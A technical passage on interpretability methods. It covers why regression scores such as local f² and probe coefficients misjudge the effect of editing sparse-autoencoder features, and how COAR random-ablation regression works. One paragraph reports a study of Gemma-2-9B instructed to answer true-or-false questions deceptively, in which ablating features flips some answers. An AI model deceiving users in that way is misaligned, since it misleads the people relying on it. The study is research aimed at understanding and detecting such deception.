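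The main selection method, FDFI, builds on disentangled feature importance, which Du and colleagues proposed for attributing shared signal. FDFI fits a regularised linear regression of the outcome on 329 to 679 SAE features, depending on the model. In the two-predictor example with a correlation of 0.9, disentangled importance gives each predictor 1.9, half of the explained variance, whereas LOCO gives each 0.19. FDFI therefore differs from local f², but both use only recorded activations and outcomes.

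Guo and colleagues compare two predictions of what an edit will do:

- The *intervention attribution* is the first-order effect of a stated edit. For each prompt, it multiplies the edit by the slope of the output in the direction of the edit, and then averages over prompts. If the slope is 0.2 and the edit lowers the activation by 3, the predicted change is −0.6. One backward pass per prompt, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, gives the slopes for every feature at once.
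- The *probe-implied change* comes from a regression. The probe is a linear regression of the outcome on one recorded score, here the strength of the feature's direction at the last token of the prompt. Its coefficient times the average edit to that score is the predicted change.

### What recorded data cannot determine

Suppose a layer has two coordinates, a and b, and an analyst has recorded their values and the output on two prompts. The output is 0 when a and b are both 0, and 1 when a is 1 and b is 0. The network might compute a or a + 100b, since both functions fit the recordings perfectly. But raising b by 1 does not change the first function's output, while it raises the second's by 100. Any other number, positive or negative, could replace the 100, so the recordings do not determine even the sign of b's effect.

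Guo and colleagues prove this in general. If an edit's average is not a combination of differences between recorded activations, recorded data do not determine the edit's first-order effect unless something else is known that rules out an extra linear term like 100b. The result covers every score computed from recorded activations and outcomes, including correlations, FDFI and a local f² fitted to recorded activations. In the example, all these scores are the same for both functions.

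In the experiment, more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lies in directions along which the compared prompts did not vary. This is partly because each group has at most eleven evaluation prompts, which can vary in at most ten directions, while the layers have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. With enough varied prompts, the recordings might cover every direction, in which case the theorem would no longer apply.

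### Three sources of the gap

Even then, a regression coefficient can differ from the effect of an edit. Guo and colleagues split the difference exactly into three terms:

probe-implied change − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

The Stein residual appears when the output is a nonlinear function of the feature, because the regression fits a single line across all the prompts, and the slope of that line can differ from the network's average local slope.

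The omitted-variable term appears because an edit changes only the feature itself, whereas a regression also attributes to the feature the effects of everything that varies with it, including activations at tokens the probe does not use.

The edit-gradient covariance is nonzero when the edit is larger on prompts where the network is more sensitive to it. It is zero for steering by a fixed amount, but it can be large for ablation because the size of the edit depends on how active the feature was.

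Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. The last column of the table adds the actual average change in the output, which can be calculated from the functions.

| Main source of the gap | Recorded activations | Output | Edit | Probe-implied | Attribution | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | x is −1 or 1 | x³ | add 1 to x | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | two identical coordinates | the second coordinate | add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
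| Edit-gradient covariance | x is 0 or 2 | x²/4 | set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the third example, the probe is exactly right, but the attribution is twice the true effect. Attribution extrapolates from the local slope, and changing x from 2 to 0 is too large an edit for that to be accurate.

The second example shows the problem with local f² most clearly. If a little noise is added to the outcome so that f² is defined, f² is 0 for each coordinate because each duplicates the other. This is correct for the first coordinate, which the network doesn't use, but wrong for the second, which is the only one it uses. If the coordinates always agree, more recordings would not fix this, but setting the coordinates independently would.

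The directions of SAE features overlap a great deal, though the features are rarely exact copies. Guo and colleagues estimated variance inflation factors for the strength of each selected feature's direction, given the directions of the other active features, and found medians of 78 to 142 across the four models. In a linear regression on these strengths, refitting without a typical feature would give an f² roughly a hundredth of the value obtained by freezing the model and setting the feature to its mean. The SAE activations may be less correlated, since most are zero on any given token.

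### How large the gap is

For features selected by FDFI, the median attribution under steering is only 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model. Sampling noise explains part of this gap, because noisy coefficients tend to be too large in absolute value. In simulations where the true coefficient equalled the attribution, noise alone gave median ratios of 7% to 23%. Each model's observed ratio is lower than the ratio in any of its 20,000 simulations.

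Attribution predicted the effect of small steering steps almost perfectly. This is a weak test, because the steps changed the answer's probability by a median of less than 0.1%, and a slope should accurately predict the effect of such small steps.

Ablating single features is a harder test. Gradient predictions had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases where the ablation had an effect, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scores below 50% because it often predicts no change, which counts as a wrong sign. This happens because it uses only the last token, and many SAE features are active only on earlier ones.

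Guo and colleagues also tried probes that average over all the tokens in the prompt. These rarely missed an edit completely, but their sign still disagreed with the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases, and they typically overstated its size by a factor of 3 to 18. The choice of token therefore explains much of the probe's poor score on signs, but not all of it.

Since f² has no sign, the sign test does not apply to it directly. An analyst who uses f² to choose features needs to know whether features with high scores also have large effects.

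### Choosing features

Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI selected 39 features for the language task. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403 with an edit a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required attribution to have selected the more effective set of features, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches between rank and effect are.

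They also checked how often each method's top-ranked feature was the one with the largest steering response per unit of steering, across 28 model-task combinations. Choosing a feature at random would succeed in about 3.3 of them.

| Size of the steering step | FDFI | Probe coefficient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation of the feature's score | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| The feature's maximum activation | 3 | 1 | 16 |
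| Twice the maximum | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Five times the maximum | 2 | 3 | 5 |

FDFI is no better than chance at finding the strongest feature among those it selected. Attribution is perfect for small steps but little better than chance for the largest. At five times the maximum activation, its estimate is off by more than half the estimate's size for 65% to 74% of the features FDFI selected.

In another comparison, Guo and colleagues selected up to ten features per task with each of several methods, then ablated each set on prompts the attribution method had not used. The sets chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations. They also had a larger average effect than FDFI's sets in 23 of the 28, but the 95% interval for the average difference includes zero when the analysis allows for variation between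 tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, FDFI's sets had the larger average effect, and sets chosen by a simple difference in mean activation did about as well as those chosen by attribution.

Summed attributions can also be wrong. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, the attributions of ten features added up to a predicted rise of 0.32 standardised units in the answer's log-probability, but ablating all ten lowered it by 0.07.

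Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mismatch in a version of Gemma-2-9B instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how well their directions matched those of a truth probe, and separately by the gradient of the model's answer. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Ablating features from both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while ablating equally large sets found only through the probe flipped 6%.

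The probe ranking in that test doesn't account for how active each feature is. When Tiwari and colleagues included activation in the ranking, still without using the model's gradients, ablating the top 16 features flipped 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 chosen by direction alone. A regression on recorded activations also accounts for how much each feature's activation varies, so the 6.1% result understates how many answers might flip if such a regression chose the features.

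Other work separates what activates a feature from what the feature does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature two scores. The input score measures how well the tokens the feature promotes match the tokens that activate it, and the output score measures how well the promoted tokens match the feature's effect on generated text. Features with high output scores steered well, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each hidden unit in an image classifier raises or lowers the output. Disabling recognition of a class required removing fewer units when they were selected by these contributions than when they were selected by activation.

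### Too many features for the data

Local f² has a further problem when there are thousands of features. Even irrelevant features have a positive f² on average, because a regression can use them to fit the noise in its own data.

Suppose an analyst records 1,000 prompts and regresses the outcome on 900 features, ten of which are irrelevant. The full model has 1,000 − 900 − 1 = 99 residual degrees of freedom, and the model without those ten features has 109. The expected squared error on the fitted data is proportional to the residual degrees of freedom, so f² for the ten features should be about 109 / 99 − 1 = 0.10. If the noise is normally distributed, the exact expectation is 10 / 97, or 0.103. The ten irrelevant features together therefore have an f² about five times Cohen's threshold for a small effect. With 100,000 prompts, their f² would be only about 0.0001.

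Computing the errors on held-out prompts removes this upward bias. If the features are normally distributed, the expected held-out error is about 10.2 times the noise variance for the full model and about 9.2 times for the reduced model. This gives an f² of about −0.09, correctly indicating that the regression predicts better without the ten features. But both regressions still predict very badly, and a useful feature's f² would also be too low. As well as held-out data, the analyst needs either many more prompts than features or a regularised regression.

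An ordinary regression with at least as many features as prompts usually fits the data exactly, which leaves f² undefined. Each of the four SAEs that Guo and colleagues used has more than twice as many features as there were selection prompts, so a regression on all of an SAE's features would need regularisation.

Testing features one at a time avoids the exact fit but produces many chance findings. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, studied an SAE with 32,768 features on 4,096 movie-review excerpts, with the true sentiment label as the outcome. If none of the features were related to sentiment, about 1,600 would still pass a test at the 5% level.

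Enkhbayar addresses this by giving each feature an artificial partner, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the outcome. A feature counts as a discovery only if the regression gives it clearly more weight than its knockoff. The method selected 129 features, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average. The guarantee of meeting that target depends on approximating the activations by a normal distribution, which is questionable for features that are usually zero.

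The method also needs more observations than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active features. That may exclude rare but important ones. One of the three highest-ranked discoveries was active on only 5% of the excerpts. A true discovery here is a feature that helps predict sentiment, but ablating it may still have little effect.

### Feature splitting and the choice of block

The f² of a concept also depends on how finely the SAE divides it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for question marks, periods and commas. This feature splitting becomes more severe in larger dictionaries.

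Suppose a feature is 1 on 10% of prompts and 0 on the rest, and the outcome is the feature plus noise with variance 1. The feature's f² equals its variance, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A larger SAE splits it into five features, each active on a different 2% of the prompts. The f² of each, given the other four, is 0.0196. All five fall below Cohen's mark of 0.02 for a small effect, although the network has not changed and the five together still have an f² of 0.09.

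Each of the five features has a small f² because it covers few prompts. Collinearity is not the cause, since the features are never active together and are only weakly correlated. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) shows that splitting can also lower scores based on a network's weights, because each part may carry only a scaled-down version of the original signal.

The analyst can put the parts of a split feature back together in one block, but first has to find them. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three definitions of similarity: whether two features have similar directions, whether they are active on the same inputs, and whether removing them changes the output in similar ways on the same inputs. They prove that the first two can disagree completely. In their model of a split, the parts have the same direction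 but are never active together, so grouping by direction would combine them, while the other two definitions would keep them apart even though each part has the same kind of effect when it is active.

The blocks also change with the size of the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that features from a small SAE can combine in a larger one as well as split. A small SAE might have separate features for colours and shapes, while a larger one has a single feature for each coloured shape, which could belong in either the colour block or the shape block.

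A feature's name can also be misleading. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that appears to detect words starting with S but does not activate on "short". A separate feature for "short" carries the first-letter information, and ablating it has by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name that letter. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and found it in every language-model SAE they tested. A block for "starts with S" would have to include the "short" feature, which an analyst choosing features by name would probably leave out.

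### Using f² to find candidates

Guo and colleagues accept that scores from recorded data are useful for finding candidate features, as long as researchers test the effects of edits separately. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) similarly call such scores a "coarse but informative signal" in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. They observe that features split from the same concept can steer about equally well despite very different scores. Their method starts with the highest-scoring features and adds lower-ranked features with similar directions. This improved the steering success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and scoring method, though by at most 4.5 percentage points.

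The results for FDFI support this use of recorded data. FDFI ranks features poorly within the sets selected with it, but those sets had at least ten times the average ablation effect of sets selected by probe coefficient. This is probably because a feature with a large coefficient can be almost never active, so ablating it usually changes nothing. Both FDFI and f² also take into account how much a feature varies.

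However, f² would miss some candidates that FDFI finds, because it gives low scores to features that share their signal with others. None of these experiments tested f² itself. Anyone with access to the network's weights can also screen every feature by attribution, which takes one backward pass per prompt. Shortlisted features still need to be ablated or steered individually at the intended strength, because neither f² nor attribution reliably predicts the effect of a large edit.

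## Regressing the output on random ablations

Ablating one component at a time shows each component's effect only in an otherwise intact network. Experimenters can instead ablate many randomly chosen components at once and use regression to separate their effects. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call this approach component attribution via regression (COAR). Its linear model never fits perfectly in practice, so f² is finite even though the outcome is the network's own output.

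### The algorithm

COAR explains the network's output on one input at a time, such as a single photograph. The experimenter decides what counts as a component, how to ablate it and what fraction of the components to ablate. The method then has four steps:

1. Draw a random subset of the components, of the chosen size, and ablate it.
2. Run the network on the input and record the output.
3. Repeat this with thousands of new subsets.
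4. Fit a linear regression of the output on a set of switches, one per component, each equal to 1 if the component was on and 0 if it was off.

A switch's coefficient estimates how much the output rises when that component is on. The predicted output for a new subset is the intercept plus the coefficients of the components still on. Shah and colleagues measure an image classifier's output by its margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class.

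*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) groups COAR with two older linear methods, LIME (which removes parts of the input) and datamodels (which remove training examples).

Each row of COAR's regression is the same network processing the same input with different parts missing, whereas each row in Cohen's studies is a different person. All the variance in COAR's outcome therefore comes from the ablations, and a component's f² applies to that one input.

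### How well a linear model predicts

Shah and colleagues tested the fitted models on new random subsets. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual outputs for new subsets of the same size as those used for fitting. Most of the components are small, such as a filter (a pattern detector in an image network) or a weight vector (one row of a weight matrix).

| Network and task | Components | Ablations | Fraction ablated | Correlation |
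|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images | 2,306 filters | 50,000 | 10% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 22,720 filters | 100,000 | 5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 200,000 | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors | 100,000 | 2.5% | 0.66 |

Squaring these correlations gives an approximate R² of 0.42 for ResNet-50 to 0.72 for GPT-2, a good fit for a model that ignores every interaction between components. Adding up the effects of single ablations does much worse. On ResNet-50, the correlation is 0.34, or about 12% of the variance, because a filter's effect in the intact network poorly predicts its effect when 5% of the filters are missing.

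The coefficients are also useful when very few components are ablated. Shah and colleagues used them to choose eight filters, out of ResNet-50's 22,720, whose removal should impair recognition of chain-link fences. Ablating those eight reduced accuracy on that class from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy about the same.

### The f² of a switch

Suppose the experimenter turns each component off independently with probability q. Each switch then has variance q(1 − q), and no switch predicts any other. If the analyst drops one switch and refits, the remaining coefficients stay the same, apart from sampling error. The squared error rises by the squared coefficient w² times the switch's variance, so

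f² = w² · q(1 − q) / residual variance

Of all the methods, this one comes closest to Cohen's setting. The reduced model is an ordinary refitted regression, and there is no collinearity to distort f². Even if two heads' activations always agree, the experimenter sets their ablation switches independently.

COAR departs from this design by ablating exactly the same number of components each time, so the switches always add up to the same total. Any two switches are almost uncorrelated, but any switch can be calculated exactly from all the others. Dropping a single switch therefore doesn't worsen the regression's fit, and every component has a textbook f² of exactly 0. This doesn't affect COAR's predictions, but anyone reporting f² should draw the switches independently.

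When the switches are independent, the components' f² values add up to their joint f², R² / (1 − R²). For ResNet-18, that total would be about 1.2, so at most 60 of the 2,306 filters could reach Cohen's benchmark of 0.02 for a small effect, and the average would be 0.0005. As with split SAE features, Cohen's benchmarks are of little use here because f² depends so much on how finely the experimenter divides the network.

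All the switches also share the same q and residual variance, so within one regression f² ranks the components in the same order as the absolute values of their coefficients.

### Two components that back each other up

Random ablation can reveal redundancy that single ablation misses. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of two components is on and 0 if both are off, an extreme version of the backup heads in GPT-2-small. Ablating either component alone leaves the output at 1, so each appears to contribute nothing.

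If each component is now turned off independently with probability 0.5, the four combinations are equally likely. The best linear model predicts 1.25 when both components are on, 0.75 when one is on and 0.25 when neither is. Each prediction is off by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 0.0625. If the model leaves out the first component, its best prediction is 1 when the second is on and 0.5 when it is off, and the mean squared error rises to 0.125. The f² of the first component is therefore 0.125 / 0.0625 − 1 = 1, and by symmetry the second has the same value.

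For other values of q, each coefficient equals q, because turning one component on matters only when the other is off. The residual variance is [q(1 − q)]², which gives

f² = q² · q(1 − q) / [q(1 − q)]² = q / (1 − q)

In the opposite case, both components are necessary, so the output is 1 only when both are on. Each component's coefficient is then 1 − q, and its f² is (1 − q) / q.

| Chance of ablation, q | f² of each if either is enough | f² of each if both are necessary |
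|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.33 |

f² now detects the redundant components, but the experimenter's choice of q determines whether their effect looks trivial or very large. At q = 0.5, f² cannot distinguish a component with a perfect backup from one the network needs to function.

As q approaches 0, the regression approaches ablating one component at a time in an otherwise intact network. The f² of a redundant component goes to 0 and that of a necessary one goes to infinity, so the zero-denominator problem returns.

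Larger groups of redundant components are harder to detect. If any one of three components is enough to produce the output, each has an f² of 0.25 when components are ablated independently with probability q = 0.5, but only 0.009 when q = 0.1.

Repeating the experiment at a second value of q can distinguish the two kinds of pair, because a redundant component's coefficient rises with q and a necessary one's falls. The coefficient of a component that simply adds to the output stays the same. Averaging the coefficient over all values of q from 0 to 1 gives the component's Shapley value, which doesn't depend on q but can't distinguish the pairs, since it is 0.5 in both.

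### Choosing the ablation fraction

Researchers have ablated very different fractions of a network's components. Shah and colleagues ablated 2.5% to 10% in the experiments above. They wanted the ablated networks to still resemble the original, and ablating 15% greatly reduced the ResNets' accuracy, though not a vision transformer's.

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ablated 1% to 5% of the attention heads at a time in Llama and Qwen models. Their results show why zero ablation of many heads would fail. Llama-3.1-8B has two heads in an early layer that each reduce accuracy on mathematics by about 81 percentage points when ablated alone. At q = 0.5, three quarters of the ablated networks would lack at least one of these heads. Such a network can hardly do mathematics, so we could learn almost nothing from it about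 the other heads.

However, ablating a small fraction of heads rarely removes a head together with its backup. For the mathematics task, Bair and colleagues ran 100 ablations of 2% of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. Those runs remove a given pair of heads together 0.04 times on average, so they will almost certainly not show what happens without both. By contrast, the ResNet-18 experiment removes a given pair of filters together about 500 times.

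Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, tested ten models on naming the main object in a picture, ablating 75% of the attention heads at a time. Ablating one head at a time had shown little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, in 80% of cases no head accounted for more than 5% of the answer's logit. With 10,000 random ablations per picture, the linear model reached an average R² of 0.77 to 0.92 on held-out ablations, depending on the model tested.

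Their milder method made such heavy ablation possible. It replaces only the information a head takes from the picture, using averages over other pictures, and does not change how the head processes text.

Kim and colleagues then turned heads on one by one in a fully ablated network, starting with those with the largest coefficients. They needed fewer heads to restore 80% of the logit than when they ranked heads by single ablation. Ablation fractions above 50% gave better rankings than lower ones. Starting with every head off favours coefficients estimated with most heads off, but the higher fractions also did better when Kim and colleagues removed heads from the intact network.

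For a redundant pair, f² rises from 0.01 to 3 as the ablated fraction rises from 1% to 75%. The fit of the whole regression also changes with the fraction. Shah and colleagues fitted the GPT-2 coefficients with 2.5% of the components ablated. The coefficients' predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the actual outputs when 5% were ablated, and 0.89 when 1% were ablated. These correlations correspond to a joint f² for all the components of about 2.2 and 3.8. Shah and colleagues also found that coefficients predict best at fractions close to the one used to fit them.

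Any report of an f² from this design therefore needs to include q. A low q is better for studying the network in normal use, and a high q is better for studying what it could still do after losing many parts, provided the ablated networks still work.

### Interaction in the residual

In most of Cohen's applications, the residual contains measurement error and unrecorded influences. For a fixed input, though, the ablation switches normally determine a trained network's output completely. Apart from error in estimating the coefficients, the residual then consists of interactions that the linear model leaves out.

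In the two-component example, adding the product of the two switches as a third predictor removes the error and makes the f² of each component infinite. The values in the table are finite only because the analyst fitted a linear model to an output that isn't linear in the switches. For the same reason, LOCO with a fully flexible model would give a different numerator and a denominator of zero.

More ablations do not remove this kind of residual. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) masked random parts of the input to several models and compared a linear model of the output with a tree-based one, which can represent interactions. As they added more masks, the linear model's R² levelled off while the tree-based model's kept rising.

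Butler and colleagues also applied both methods to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, using history questions and 5,000 random subsets of the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. A head with the same coefficient and the same q could therefore have a smaller f² in a regression on late layers than in one on early layers, only because its neighbours interact more. When they used each method to choose which heads to keep, the method with interactions consistently produced more accurate networks.

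Bair and colleagues reply that interactions are unnecessary for finding the few heads a task depends on most. They compared their linear method with ProxySPEX by ablating the top five mathematics heads each found. Ablating the heads found by the linear method, which used 300 ablations across all 1,024 heads, reduced accuracy by 41.1 percentage points. Ablating those found by ProxySPEX, which used 500 ablations and searched only 96 heads, reduced it by 41.9 points. Butler and colleagues had used ten times as many ablations for a search of that size, so the comparison does not show how well ProxySPEX performs with that many.

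*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) uses a similar regression to choose attention heads for passing information between models. It calls the linear fit "a ranking heuristic, not an assumption that attention heads act independently". That description suits ranking heads by their coefficients, but it gives less support to f², because the size of f² depends directly on how much the heads interact.

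Choosing at random which components to ablate also doesn't prevent spoofing, and Shah and colleagues stress that ablating a component differs from removing it. A milder ablation reduces the problem. When they halved the activations of ResNet-18's filters instead of setting them to zero, the network's outputs stayed close to the original even with 30% of the filters affected, and the linear model's correlation was above 0.75 for most ablated fractions between 1% and 40%.

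### Cost

An ordinary regression needs more ablations than components, and usually many more for precise estimates. The 50,000 ablations for ResNet-18 are about 22 times as many as testing each filter once would take. Shah and colleagues found that using a fifth as many lowered the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.65, but that is still 10,000 runs per image. Kim and colleagues needed 0.81 GPU hours for one image, or about 160 GPU hours for 200.

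The number of ablations needed is manageable for a small set of components. With 5,000 independent ablations of the heads of GPT-2-small, even an f² of 0.002 would correspond to an F-statistic of about 10. An SAE with 24,576 features would need far more than 5,000 ablations.

Bair and colleagues need far fewer ablations because they use the Lasso, a regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. This works if only a few heads matter. With 100 ablations, they found five heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 48 percentage points. Removing the set found by testing all 1,024 heads individually lowered accuracy by the same amount.

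The two methods often produced different top fives. Across three repetitions with 100 ablations, the Lasso's top five included on average only a third of the heads in the top five from single ablation. With 300 ablations, it included just over half. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads have most of the effect and the others in each top five matter little. With so few ablations, however, the f² of an ordinary regression is still undefined.
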